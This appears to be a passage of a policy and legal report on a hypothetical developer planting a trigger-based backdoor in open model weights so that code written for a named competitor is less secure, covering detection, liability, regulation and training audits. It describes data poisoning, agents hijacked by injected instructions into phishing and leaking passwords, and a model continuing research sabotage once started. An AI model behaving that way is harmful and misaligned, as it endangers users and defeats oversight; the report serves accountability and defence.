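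DeepSeek also lacks the commercial motive, since writing bad software for Tibetan organisations would win it few customers. A political motive is possible, but a state that wanted to break into those organisations' systems would probably choose flaws it could find again rather than a modest rise in all kinds of mistakes.

The numbers are nevertheless close to those in the running case, in which B's name raised the rate of security holes from 8% to 12%. CrowdStrike's work shows that outsiders can look for such a difference in a very large open-weight model without knowing how its developer trained it. But the difference reveals little about intent. Haselhorst and colleagues had the same problem with political censorship in Chinese models. They could show that the censorship arose in the later stages of training, but not that anyone had put it there deliberately.

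### What American government tests found

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to assess the risks of adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors.

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025, did not report finding a backdoor. Its tests measured capability, security and censorship but did not search for hidden triggers, so they are weak evidence that the models have no backdoors.

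The most relevant test put malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. An attacker could use such a weakness to do much of what a backdoor would allow, and a developer that left it there deliberately could claim to have been careless. But any attacker could exploit it against any user, so it would be a poor way for a developer to harm a particular competitor.

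### Separating design from accident

B's best evidence would be that the model performs worse for B than for comparable companies. Suppose B tests the model with its own name and the names of 49 such companies, and the model writes its worst code for B. If the name made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 50. The result would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the training data might happen to contain a lot of bad code from B's users. The evidence would be stronger if the model also wrote bad code for several of A's other direct competitors but good code for A's own products.

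| Evidence | What would point to design | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with different company names | The harm follows B, or A's competitors generally | Anyone with the weights |
| A's own hosted product | It writes good code even when the request mentions B | Anyone who can use the product |
| Models from other developers | They don't share the fault, so public training data is a less likely cause | Anyone |
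| Saved versions from during training | The fault appears suddenly after one particular step | A |
| Training data and reward settings | Examples or rewards that link B's name to worse code | A |
| Records of A's tests before release | Staff measured the effect on B and released the model anyway | A |
| Messages and testimony | Somebody ordered or discussed the sabotage | A, and its current and former staff |

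B can gather the first three kinds of evidence itself, but they mostly show what the model does. In the Windows dispute, programmers could find the code that detected DR DOS, while Microsoft's internal emails showed what its executives hoped to achieve. For a language model, the closest equivalent to that code would be A's training data. A would find it very hard to give an innocent explanation for a file of several hundred examples in which B's name precedes insecure programs.

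Even clear proof that someone planted the backdoor would not prove that A's management did. An employee acting alone could have added the examples, or A might have inherited the backdoor. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* uses the term *provenance entanglement* for models whose weights, teachers and synthetic training data come from several companies and countries, and notes that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models descend from Alibaba's Qwen. If A had started from another company's model, that company would be a suspect too. However, few companies would benefit as much as A from a backdoor aimed at B.

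A hidden trigger can also have a legitimate purpose. Some developers add a *watermark*, a secret input that produces a recognisable response, so that they can prove a copied model is theirs. Rachapudi and colleagues note that watermarks work the same way as backdoors. Investigators can usually tell the two apart by the payload, since a developer might have a watermark print a licence notice but has no reason to make it leave out a security check.

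A could help clear itself by giving independent investigators its saved model versions, data and test records. If it refused, B would probably need a court to order disclosure. Refusal alone would be weak evidence of guilt, because innocent developers also keep training data secret, and A may not have saved the versions that would show when the fault appeared.

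## Who is liable for the damage

Suppose investigators have found A's backdoor and have good evidence that A planted it on purpose. Three parties have suffered in different ways:

- One of B's customers, a self-employed programmer, used B's assistant to write a program that controls the heating in her own house. The program has no login check. A stranger gets in and turns the heating off in January, the pipes burst, and she breaks her wrist on the wet stairs.
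- B has lost 10,000 sales.
- C, the hospital, asked A's model for a script to move files out of B's assistant. The request contained B's name, so the script was faulty, and it put one patient's laboratory results in another patient's record.

B probably has the largest loss, but it also has the most to prove. It mostly has to show what A did and why, whereas the customer may be able to get compensation without showing that anyone meant harm. No court appears to have decided a case about a backdoor that a developer planted in released weights, so these claims would rely on laws that legislators wrote with other products in mind. Much of the law also varies between American states and between European countries, so this section uses California and Germany as its main examples.

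### What a licence can exclude

A company that downloads open weights does so under the developer's licence. *The MIT License* (Open Source Initiative), for example, provides software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for "any claim, damages or other liability", with no exception for deliberate harm. The *Apache License, Version 2.0* (Apache, 2004) excludes liability almost as broadly, except where the law requires liability, and gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as an example.

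Some developers write their own licence terms. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) excludes lost profits and indirect or punitive damages. It doesn't exclude direct losses, such as the cost of replacing the model, but lost profits would be most of B's claim. The licensee must also "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against other people's claims arising from its use of the model. If A used the same wording and B's customer sued A, A could try to make B pay. B could reply that the sentence covers only intellectual property disputes, because it is in the section on intellectual property. For Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model released in August 2026, Meta used the Apache licence instead, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

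Even the broadest of these clauses probably wouldn't protect A. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud or "willful injury to the person or property of another". In April 2025 the state's Supreme Court decided whether this also rules out a clause that only limits damages. The case, *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (Liu, 2025), concerned a supplier accused of undermining its own customer.

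New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and paid VanLaw to make it. It alleged that VanLaw had secretly promised Trader Joe's a copy of the sauce, and that it lost the account as a result. It sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages on top, but a federal court dismissed the case because the contract excluded both. The California court held that such a limit is invalid for wilful injury. Liu wrote that legislators had not meant to let companies "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". He cited similar rulings from New York, Colorado, Georgia and elsewhere. The court assumed that VanLaw's alleged conduct counted as wilful injury and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

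Companies in California can still limit what they owe for simply breaking a contract, even if they break it on purpose. This matters less to B because A promises nothing about quality in its licence, so A breaks no promise by supplying a sabotaged model. B would instead sue for fraud or for interference with its business, which are wrongs even without a contract.

C's position is weaker because A did not mean to harm C. But Liu also relied on a 2007 decision holding that clauses releasing a company from liability for gross negligence are generally unenforceable in California. C could argue that A was grossly negligent in releasing a model with a backdoor it knew might misfire.

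German law reaches a similar result more directly. Under section 276 of the Civil Code, nobody can exclude liability in advance for their own intentional wrongdoing. Section 521 makes a person who gives something away liable only for intent and gross negligence. If a court treated free model weights as a gift, A would escape liability for ordinary carelessness but not for the backdoor.

B's customer never accepted A's licence, so its exclusions don't bind her.

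### When a planted backdoor is a computer crime

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage "without authorization" to a protected computer. Nearly every computer connected to the internet counts as a protected computer. *Damage* means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

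Victims can also sue, under section 1030(g), if the violation meets one of several conditions. B could sue if the violation caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and the cost of investigating the model would count toward that amount. C could sue if the violation affected a patient's medical care or could have done so. Both would have to sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

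Section 1030(g) also bars suits over the negligent design or manufacture of software. Congress added this bar in 2001, after Toshiba agreed to a settlement worth about $2.1 billion over laptops whose faulty built-in code could corrupt data. In that case, *Shaw v. Toshiba*, a Texas court had ruled that selling a computer with faulty code could count as transmitting the code. The bar doesn't protect a company that meant to cause the damage, but B loses this claim if A persuades the court that its model wrote worse code by accident.

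A could also argue that it had authorisation because B chose to download the model. In 2010 a federal judge in California accepted a similar argument from Apple, after a software update had stopped some iPhones from working. The judge reasoned that owners who install an update voluntarily can't easily claim that it was unauthorised.

B's best reply is that the words "without authorization" describe the damage. The offences next to this one in the statute concern *access* without authorisation, so Congress evidently knew how to make that distinction. B agreed to run a model, but it didn't agree to sabotage. Several courts have leaned this way:

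- In *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996), a medical imaging company had received an update on a disk that contained hidden disabling code. The judge let its claim go ahead, even though it had installed the update itself.
- In 2018 another federal judge in California let iPhone owners sue Apple over updates that slowed down phones with old batteries. The owners had agreed to the updates but said they had never agreed to the damage. Apple later settled for up to $500 million.

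Prosecutors have applied the offence to software that the victim wanted. David Tinley, a contractor for Siemens, designed spreadsheets for the company to fail after a certain date, so that it would have to hire him to fix them. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and received six months in prison. His case is close to that of A and B, but because he pleaded guilty, no court had to rule on the argument about consent.

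B's reading fits the wording of the statute better, but the type of damage could still be a problem. A model that deletes files clearly impairs data, but if it writes a program without a security check, A could argue that nothing lost its integrity because the check was never there. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described damage and loss under the Act as technological harms, such as corrupted files, which doesn't seem to cover lost sales. In 2004, an appeals court allowed a company to recover lost business and goodwill after a competitor broke into its website, but lower courts may now follow the Supreme Court's narrower description. The Act therefore works best against the crudest payloads, which a saboteur trying to stay hidden would avoid.

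C must also show that A intended to damage a protected computer without authorisation, but A would argue that it did its best to spare everyone except B.

The European counterpart is Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems. Member states must make it a crime to seriously hinder a system, or to damage or alter data, intentionally and "without right", at least in cases that are not minor. An act is without right if the owner of the system has not authorised it and national law doesn't permit it, so the dispute over B's consent would arise here too. Companies can be liable as well as individuals. But the directive gives victims no right to sue, so B would have to sue under national law. In Germany, B could claim compensation from anyone who breaks a criminal law meant to protect people in its position.

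### Claims that B can bring as a competitor

B's most natural claims are for fraud and interference with its business, neither of which depends on A's size.

To prove fraud, B must show that A knowingly gave a false impression and meant B to rely on it, and that B reasonably did so and lost money. A's documentation might contain no false statements, for example if it reports accurate scores from tests that never included B's name. But in California, a company that tells half the truth or actively conceals a fact can have a duty to disclose what it withheld.

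In California, A is liable for interfering with B's prospective business only if A knew about B's dealings with customers and disrupted them through an act that was wrongful in itself, such as fraud. The state's Supreme Court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that B doesn't have to prove that disruption was A's purpose if A knew it was substantially certain to result.

| Claim | Does A need market power? | What B must show about A's intent | What B can recover |
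|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (California) | No | A knew the truth and meant B to rely on a false impression | Its losses, and possibly punitive damages |
| Interference with business (California) | No | A meant to disrupt B's sales or knew that it almost certainly would | Lost profits, and possibly punitive damages |
| Obstructing a competitor (Germany) | No | A's conduct was aimed at obstructing B | Lost profits and an order to stop |
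| Monopolisation (US) | Yes | A deliberately acquired or kept its power by improper means | Three times its losses |
| Attempted monopolisation (US) | A dangerous probability of getting monopoly power | A specifically intended to monopolise | Three times its losses |
| Abuse of a dominant position (EU) | Yes | Intent helps but isn't essential | Its full losses, without punitive damages |

Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolisation and attempts to monopolise, and courts have applied it to fairly crude sabotage. In *Conwood v. United States Tobacco* (2002), an appeals court upheld an award of $1.05 billion against a company with about 77% of the moist snuff market, whose sales staff had removed a competitor's display racks from shops. In the government's case against Microsoft, an appeals court ruled in 2001 that the company had unlawfully protected its monopoly, partly by misleading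 software developers about its Java programming tools. The developers thought their programs would run on any operating system, but the tools produced some that worked properly only on Windows. A company that planted a backdoor in its model would similarly be deceiving developers who build on its work.

Most AI companies would be hard to treat as monopolists. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market, and the European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%. Alibaba's 69% of new derivative models on Hugging Face is not a market share, because companies can also pay for closed models. B would have to show power in a properly defined market, perhaps for coding assistants or base models.

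B also has to show harm to competition, and the loss of one of ten similar assistants might cause little. But A gains most from sabotage in a market with few alternatives, which is also where competition law is most likely to apply.

Public authorities can act even if B doesn't sue. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive conduct even when the company responsible has no monopoly. It can also act against unfair methods of competition, as it did against Intel over its compiler. The European Commission can fine a dominant company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

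Ordinary damages may not be enough to deter a hidden backdoor. In the earlier example with free weights, A gained $200,000 from B's 10,000 lost sales. If B would have made $100 on each sale, it lost $1 million. Assuming A faced no other cost, sabotage would still be profitable unless A had more than a 20% chance of being caught and having to compensate B in full. Triple damages would lower that threshold to about 7%. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should set damages by dividing the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer is held liable. If that chance were 5%, A should pay $20 million. American courts would be unlikely to award so much, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation.

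### What the injured customer can claim

B's customer has an easier case in the European Union, where manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly applies this rule to software, including AI systems, whether supplied as a file or as an online service. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December. A 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still applies to earlier products.

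Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. The customer can claim for her wrist and her house. Her home insurer could take over the claim for the house if it had paid for the repairs. B can't claim, both because it is a company and because lost sales are a purely financial loss. C can't claim for the cost of correcting its records, but a patient physically harmed by the wrong results could claim for that harm.

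The customer has to prove her damage, the defect and the link between them. The European Union made this easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company she is suing must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court has to keep this proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
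- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The customer doesn't have to show that A planted anything, which is the hardest part of B's case. If she includes A in her lawsuit, A might have to disclose records that would also help B, although the court could decide that she doesn't need A's training data to prove a defect.

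The European Union does not count information, including "the mere source code of software", as a product, so B could argue that its assistant only gave the customer information, which she then chose to use. She would answer that the defective product was the assistant, which is software. Courts have not yet settled how the rule applies to code that a model writes.

A subtle payload also makes it harder for any one customer to prove what caused her loss. In the running example, the backdoor raises the rate of security holes from 8% to 12%. It therefore causes only a third of them (4 ÷ 12), so it probably didn't cause any particular one. It would be the more likely cause only if it more than doubled the usual rate, to above 16%. American courts have used the same doubling test in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. The customer could argue that any assistant that omits a login check is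 defective, but B would reply that all its competitors' assistants sometimes do the same. B doesn't have this problem in its own claim, because it is suing over the total effect on its sales.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Manufacturers are generally liable for injuries and property damage caused by manufacturing defects, even if they were not at fault, and a supplier can be liable for a defective component. For design defects, courts in most states consider whether a safer alternative was reasonable, and A's own model without the backdoor would be an obvious alternative. As in Europe, product liability usually does not cover purely financial losses.

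American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. The judge also let her pursue claims against Google, which she accused of supplying a component of the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision. The decision still suggests that an injured person might be able to pursue claims against the developer of an underlying model.

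A claimant in an American court can usually demand relevant documents from the other side once the case is under way. Unlike the disclosure rules in the European directive, this right applies to claims for fraud and interference, so it also helps B.

### Why B may have to pay first

The customer knows B, has paid B, and may never have heard of A. In the European Union she can claim the full amount from B, because a manufacturer is responsible for a defective component that it built into its product. EU law counts intangible items as components, so A's model should qualify. If A and B are both liable, she can recover the full amount from either of them.

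B can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the stranger who turned off the heating or by relying on a limit in its own terms of service. B could argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, which is a defence unless a member state has removed it. But courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, and B could have compared its assistant's code with and without its own name in the prompt. A couldn't sensibly use this defence, because it knew about the defect from the start.

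After paying, B can try to recover the money from A under national law. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how A released the model.

| A's position | Can the customer claim from A? | Can B recover what it paid her? |
|---|---|---|
| A released the model commercially | Yes | Yes, under national law |
| A released it commercially, was a small company at the time, and B agreed not to seek repayment | Yes | Not under the usual right of recourse |
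| A released it as free software outside any commercial activity | No | Only through another claim, such as fraud |

The last row matters most for open weights. The European Union's product liability rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and publishing software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as commercial. A manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is liable to injured people, but the software's author is not. A would naturally claim this exemption.

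B would have a good answer, because a product can be commercial even if it is free, and A sells a competing assistant and may use the open model to attract customers to its other services. It is also doubtful that open weights count as open-source software under the directive. The European Union described such software as having openly shared source code that users may freely run, study, change and redistribute. A has kept its training data secret, and some licences restrict who can use a model. Llama 4's licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

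A might instead blame B's fine-tuning. A manufacturer isn't liable if the defect probably arose after it released the product, unless the defect comes from a modification within its control, which includes any modification it authorises. An open licence authorises almost any modification, so a literal reading could make A liable even for some faults that B introduced. A court might well reject such a harsh result, because a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible.

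Even if B recovered from A what it had paid the customer, it would still have to sue separately for its lost sales. If A had no money, or kept its assets in a country that wouldn't enforce the judgment, B would also bear the cost of the customer's injuries. The rule that protects the customer can therefore increase the damage that A does to B.

C could end up in a similar position. Under the directive, an organisation that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer. If C put its script into service as part of a commercial activity, an injured patient might be able to claim from the hospital as the script's manufacturer. The patient might also be able to claim for medical negligence. C would then have to pursue A.

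Some of these claims could be brought too late. Injured people in Europe have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to compensation also expires ten years after the product came onto the market, with an exception for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product.

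### Who ought to carry the loss

Hardly anyone would dispute that a developer who deliberately planted a backdoor should pay for the damage. The disagreement is about who should pay when nobody can prove what the developer did, or when the developer can't or won't pay.

Gabriel Weil argues that developers should bear most of the responsibility. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes making them liable for certain harms without proof of negligence, with punitive damages to account for the risk of harms too large for anyone to compensate. He is mainly concerned with dangerous systems rather than sabotage, but liability without fault would also help B's customers, since A couldn't avoid liability by calling its backdoor an accident. However, it would burden honest developers too, and some might stop releasing weights.

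The computer security expert Dan Geer suggested a compromise on software liability in his 2014 talk *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, building on an idea from the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp. A supplier that provides complete source code, and lets customers disable any part of it, would owe no more than a refund. Any other supplier would be liable for the damage its software causes in normal use. Intentional harm would remain a matter for criminal law. Under this rule, releasing open weights should not limit a developer's liability to a refund, because a competitor building on the model can't read the weights as it could read source code, rebuild the model without the training data, or switch off a part it doesn't trust.

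*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) puts more of the burden on downstream companies. It argues that most rules for high-risk uses should apply to the companies that deploy a model for those uses, not to the model itself. A general model has too many possible uses for its developer to assess them all. In the running case, only B knows its current system prompt and tools, so only B can test the model under the conditions that would set off the backdoor. These tests would take thousands of coding tasks, which a company selling a coding assistant can probably afford.

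But B's tests can miss a backdoor, so it seems unfair to treat B as careless whenever one gets through. It would be fairer to call B careless only if it skipped checks that a reasonable company in its position would run. European product liability law is stricter and makes B pay injured customers however careful it was. That rule is easier to defend as insurance than as a judgement about blame, since B, unlike an injured person, can spread the cost over all its customers.

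*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2006) argues for involving intermediaries. People who write malicious software are often anonymous, abroad or without money, but internet providers are easy to find and can sometimes detect or stop the damage. The same is true of sites that host models. One scan by a host could protect thousands of companies, and the host could warn everyone who had downloaded a model later found to contain a backdoor.

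The argument for holding hosting sites liable is stronger for backdoors that outsiders plant in altered copies, because a host could compare those copies with the original. But if hosts were liable for every backdoor they missed, they might refuse models from small developers. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines how three hosting sites moderate uploads. It suggests that regulators might be able to act through these sites, but describes current moderation as limited.

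Hosts currently have relatively little liability under European law. A host that counts as a distributor is liable for a defective product only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the host doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of an injured person's request. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace that gives consumers the impression that it supplies the product itself. In the United States, hosts would probably invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for information that other people provide, but it isn't clear that a court would treat model weights as such information.

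## What regulators require and what developers can do to be trusted

Lawsuits could compensate B, its customers and C only after the damage, and B's claims would depend heavily on evidence that A holds. Regulators can act earlier by making a developer document its model and report problems. But most of their rules concern transparency or catastrophic harm, and none of the AI laws described here specifically forbids a developer from training a model to serve a competitor badly.

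Developers can also accept checks that no law requires. Many of the usual safeguards are designed to stop hackers and rogue employees, so they fail if the company's own leaders ordered the backdoor.

### What the EU AI Act asks of A

The European Union's AI Act regulates *general-purpose* models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language. Models with about a billion parameters typically reach that level, so A's model almost certainly would. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for the developer:

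- keep technical documentation about training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that plan to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The information a developer gives downstream companies has to cover where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, though the developer can protect trade secrets. If A knew that its model wrote worse code for B and didn't mention this limitation, A would arguably break the rule, whatever its motive.

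But the first two duties don't apply if A releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and describes the model's structure and use. The Commission justifies this exemption partly by the transparency that open models provide. That is a weak argument where backdoors are concerned, because publishing the weights doesn't reveal what the developer trained into them. B would still get the public training summary, but A writes it and could easily leave out a few hundred poisoned examples.

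Some open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a licence is not open enough if it bans commercial use or limits the number of users, as Llama 4's does. A developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model in certain ways, such as charging businesses for a licence. Optional paid services don't count as long as the model remains free and fully usable, so A might be able to sell its coding assistant and keep the exemption.

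The exemption never covers models with *systemic risk*, whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of data, so a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.5, would pass the threshold only after about 52 trillion tokens. A could plausibly release a very capable model that stays below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate individual models as having systemic risk.

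Developers of systemic-risk models must also test for and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The drafters of the EU's code of practice on these duties assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

### Why B may have more duties than A

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The modification must also significantly change what the model can do or the risk it poses, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* by the law firm Slaughter and May. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

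Most fine-tuning uses far less than the threshold, which is a third of the computing power used to train the base model. Cursor appears to be an exception, because it reportedly put about three times as much computing power into Composer 2 as went into the base model, or about nine times the threshold.

| Company and model | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies | Copyright policy and training summary | Systemic-risk duties |
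|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a free open-source model below 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No | Yes | No |
| A, with a paid model below 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, with any model above 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, after light fine-tuning | No | No | No |
| B, after using more than a third of the original computing power | For its own changes | For its own changes | Yes, if the model has systemic risk |

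B could end up with heavier duties than A. Suppose A trained its model with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and B then trained it further with three times as many. The cumulative total for B's model includes A's training, so it is 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. B would be presumed to have a systemic-risk model, while A would need only a copyright policy and a training summary.

B might not know how much computing power A used to train its model, particularly if A is exempt from documenting it. In that case, under the guidelines, B can compare the computing power it used for its own training with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for an ordinary general-purpose model.

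### What the Commission can do about it

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the earlier example with free weights, A gained $200,000 by sabotaging B. A $15 million fine would outweigh that gain if A thought it had more than about a 1.3% chance of having to pay.

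The Commission can also demand information, order changes and recall a model. A recall could stop new downloads, but it wouldn't remove the copies that B and C already have. The power to demand information is probably more useful to B, because the Commission could ask A for records before B had enough evidence to sue. Even exempt developers have to cooperate, but A may have few records to hand over if the law never required it to keep them.

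The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A backdoor that put insecure code in thousands of products might count as a cyber risk, but one that only caused a company to lose 10,000 subscriptions to a competitor would not.

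The Code could still apply to the customer whose pipes burst. Signatories must report serious harm to a person's health or property within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They must eventually explain the cause, which for A would mean confessing. Signatories must also make it easier for downstream companies to report incidents to the developer or to the Commission's AI Office, and B would do better to contact the AI Office if it suspected A.

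### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most of the Act's other requirements take effect on 11 December 2027.

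Under the Act, B is a manufacturer if it sells its assistant as a program that customers install. If someone used the backdoor to steal passwords through the assistant, B would have to report it. But if the assistant leaves a login check out of a customer's heating program, the weakness is in the customer's program, and B could argue that its own product has no vulnerability to report. A has duties only if it supplies the model commercially and the Act treats model weights as software.

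From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to tell a component's maker about any vulnerability they find in the component. If B found A's backdoor, this rule could require B to tell A. B should therefore secure its evidence before notifying A.

### American rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main American laws on the most advanced models. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the two laws as substantially identical. Both require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan.

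California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. B's loss of $1 million doesn't meet this definition, because lost profits are not property damage and the amount is a thousandth of the threshold.

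Both laws mention hidden behaviour, but in provisions about models that act against their developer, whereas A's model would be doing what A trained it to do. Developers' plans must cover the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight while the company is using it internally. Under California's law, developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

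The federal government has treated foreign models mainly as a national security problem. In early 2025 the Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek. The Commerce Department can ban technology from companies linked to countries it considers adversaries, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It is less clear whether that power extends to weights that anyone can download for free. These measures depend on where the developer is based, so they would not protect B if A were American.

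### A risk assessment that assumes an honest developer

Section 2.4.3.1 of the Fable 5 system card contains the assessment, mentioned earlier, of whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers on its own initiative. Anthropic was mainly concerned that sabotaged research could make a later catastrophe more likely, and did not consider a competitor's lost sales.

Anthropic gave two moderately strong reasons for thinking the risk was low: the model probably has no consistent goals that would lead it to sabotage research, and Anthropic restricts the use of Fable for building competing models. Anthropic considered monitoring a weaker safeguard, because it sees much less of what its models do at other companies. Outside testers found that the underlying model, Mythos 5, was more likely than earlier models to continue sabotaging research when the testers had written the first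 steps of the sabotage. Anthropic didn't regard this as actively dangerous, because the model had not started the sabotage itself.

The system card's next section, on government decisions, considers backdoors that outsiders might plant by poisoning Anthropic's training data. Anthropic had seen no successful attack of this kind, but it admitted that it couldn't test its models under realistic enough government conditions to be confident of catching one. Neither section considers whether Anthropic might plant a backdoor itself.

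That omission is understandable, since a company planning to sabotage its competitors would be unlikely to disclose this in a risk assessment. For the same reason, B can't learn much about A's intentions from a similar document written by A.

### Proving what went into the model

Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives are unusually dangerous insiders because they can override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as one precedent for what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. The company's cars recognised official tests and ran more cleanly during them, much as A's model would behave well for anyone but B.

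Letting outsiders check how the company made the model reduces the need to trust its executives. If A published its training data, B could search the data for B's name, but B would have to trust that A had published everything. The most thorough check is to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same model. This costs as much as the original training, and the two models may not match exactly even if A is honest, because small rounding differences accumulate.

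Repeating only parts of the training takes less computation than repeating all of it. Developers regularly save versions of a model during training, called *checkpoints*. A could give an outside organisation the hash of each checkpoint as it was made, so that A couldn't secretly replace one later. An inspector would then choose some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeat the training for those intervals with the data A says it used, and compare the results with A's checkpoints. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed methods along these lines in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

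Suppose the training has 1,000 equal intervals and the inspector repeats 50 of them at random, using 5% of the original computing power. The inspector would have a more than 99% chance of picking at least one interval with undeclared examples if A spread them over 100 intervals, but only a 5% chance if A put them all in one. The inspector could do better by always repeating the last stages of training, which usually take less computing power and are where researchers have most often planted backdoors. Even then, a few poisoned examples might change the weights too little to stand out from the rounding differences.

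Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage, mainly to stop someone from swapping in a poisoned model. This works well against a junior employee, but the developer's leaders could have the poisoned version signed. The signing records therefore help against them only if someone outside the company holds a copy.

### Auditors who can see the training

Most companies would be reluctant to publish all their training data, but they could show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The EU's Code already requires outside evaluators for most systemic-risk models. These evaluators must not depend on the developer through financial or management ties. They should get relevant training data and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

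In practice, auditors may see much less. Before Mythos 5 was released, the research organisation METR tested it through Anthropic's service, with background information and a small amount of additional evidence from the company. METR ran the model on 38 difficult software tasks and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The assessment was meant to judge whether the model could automate AI research, not to find backdoors.

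To protect B, an auditor would need to test A's model with the real system prompts and tools of A's competitors. B might share these with an independent auditor but not with A. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing an evaluator's test inputs without permission, so if A complied, it wouldn't learn which competitors the auditor was testing for.

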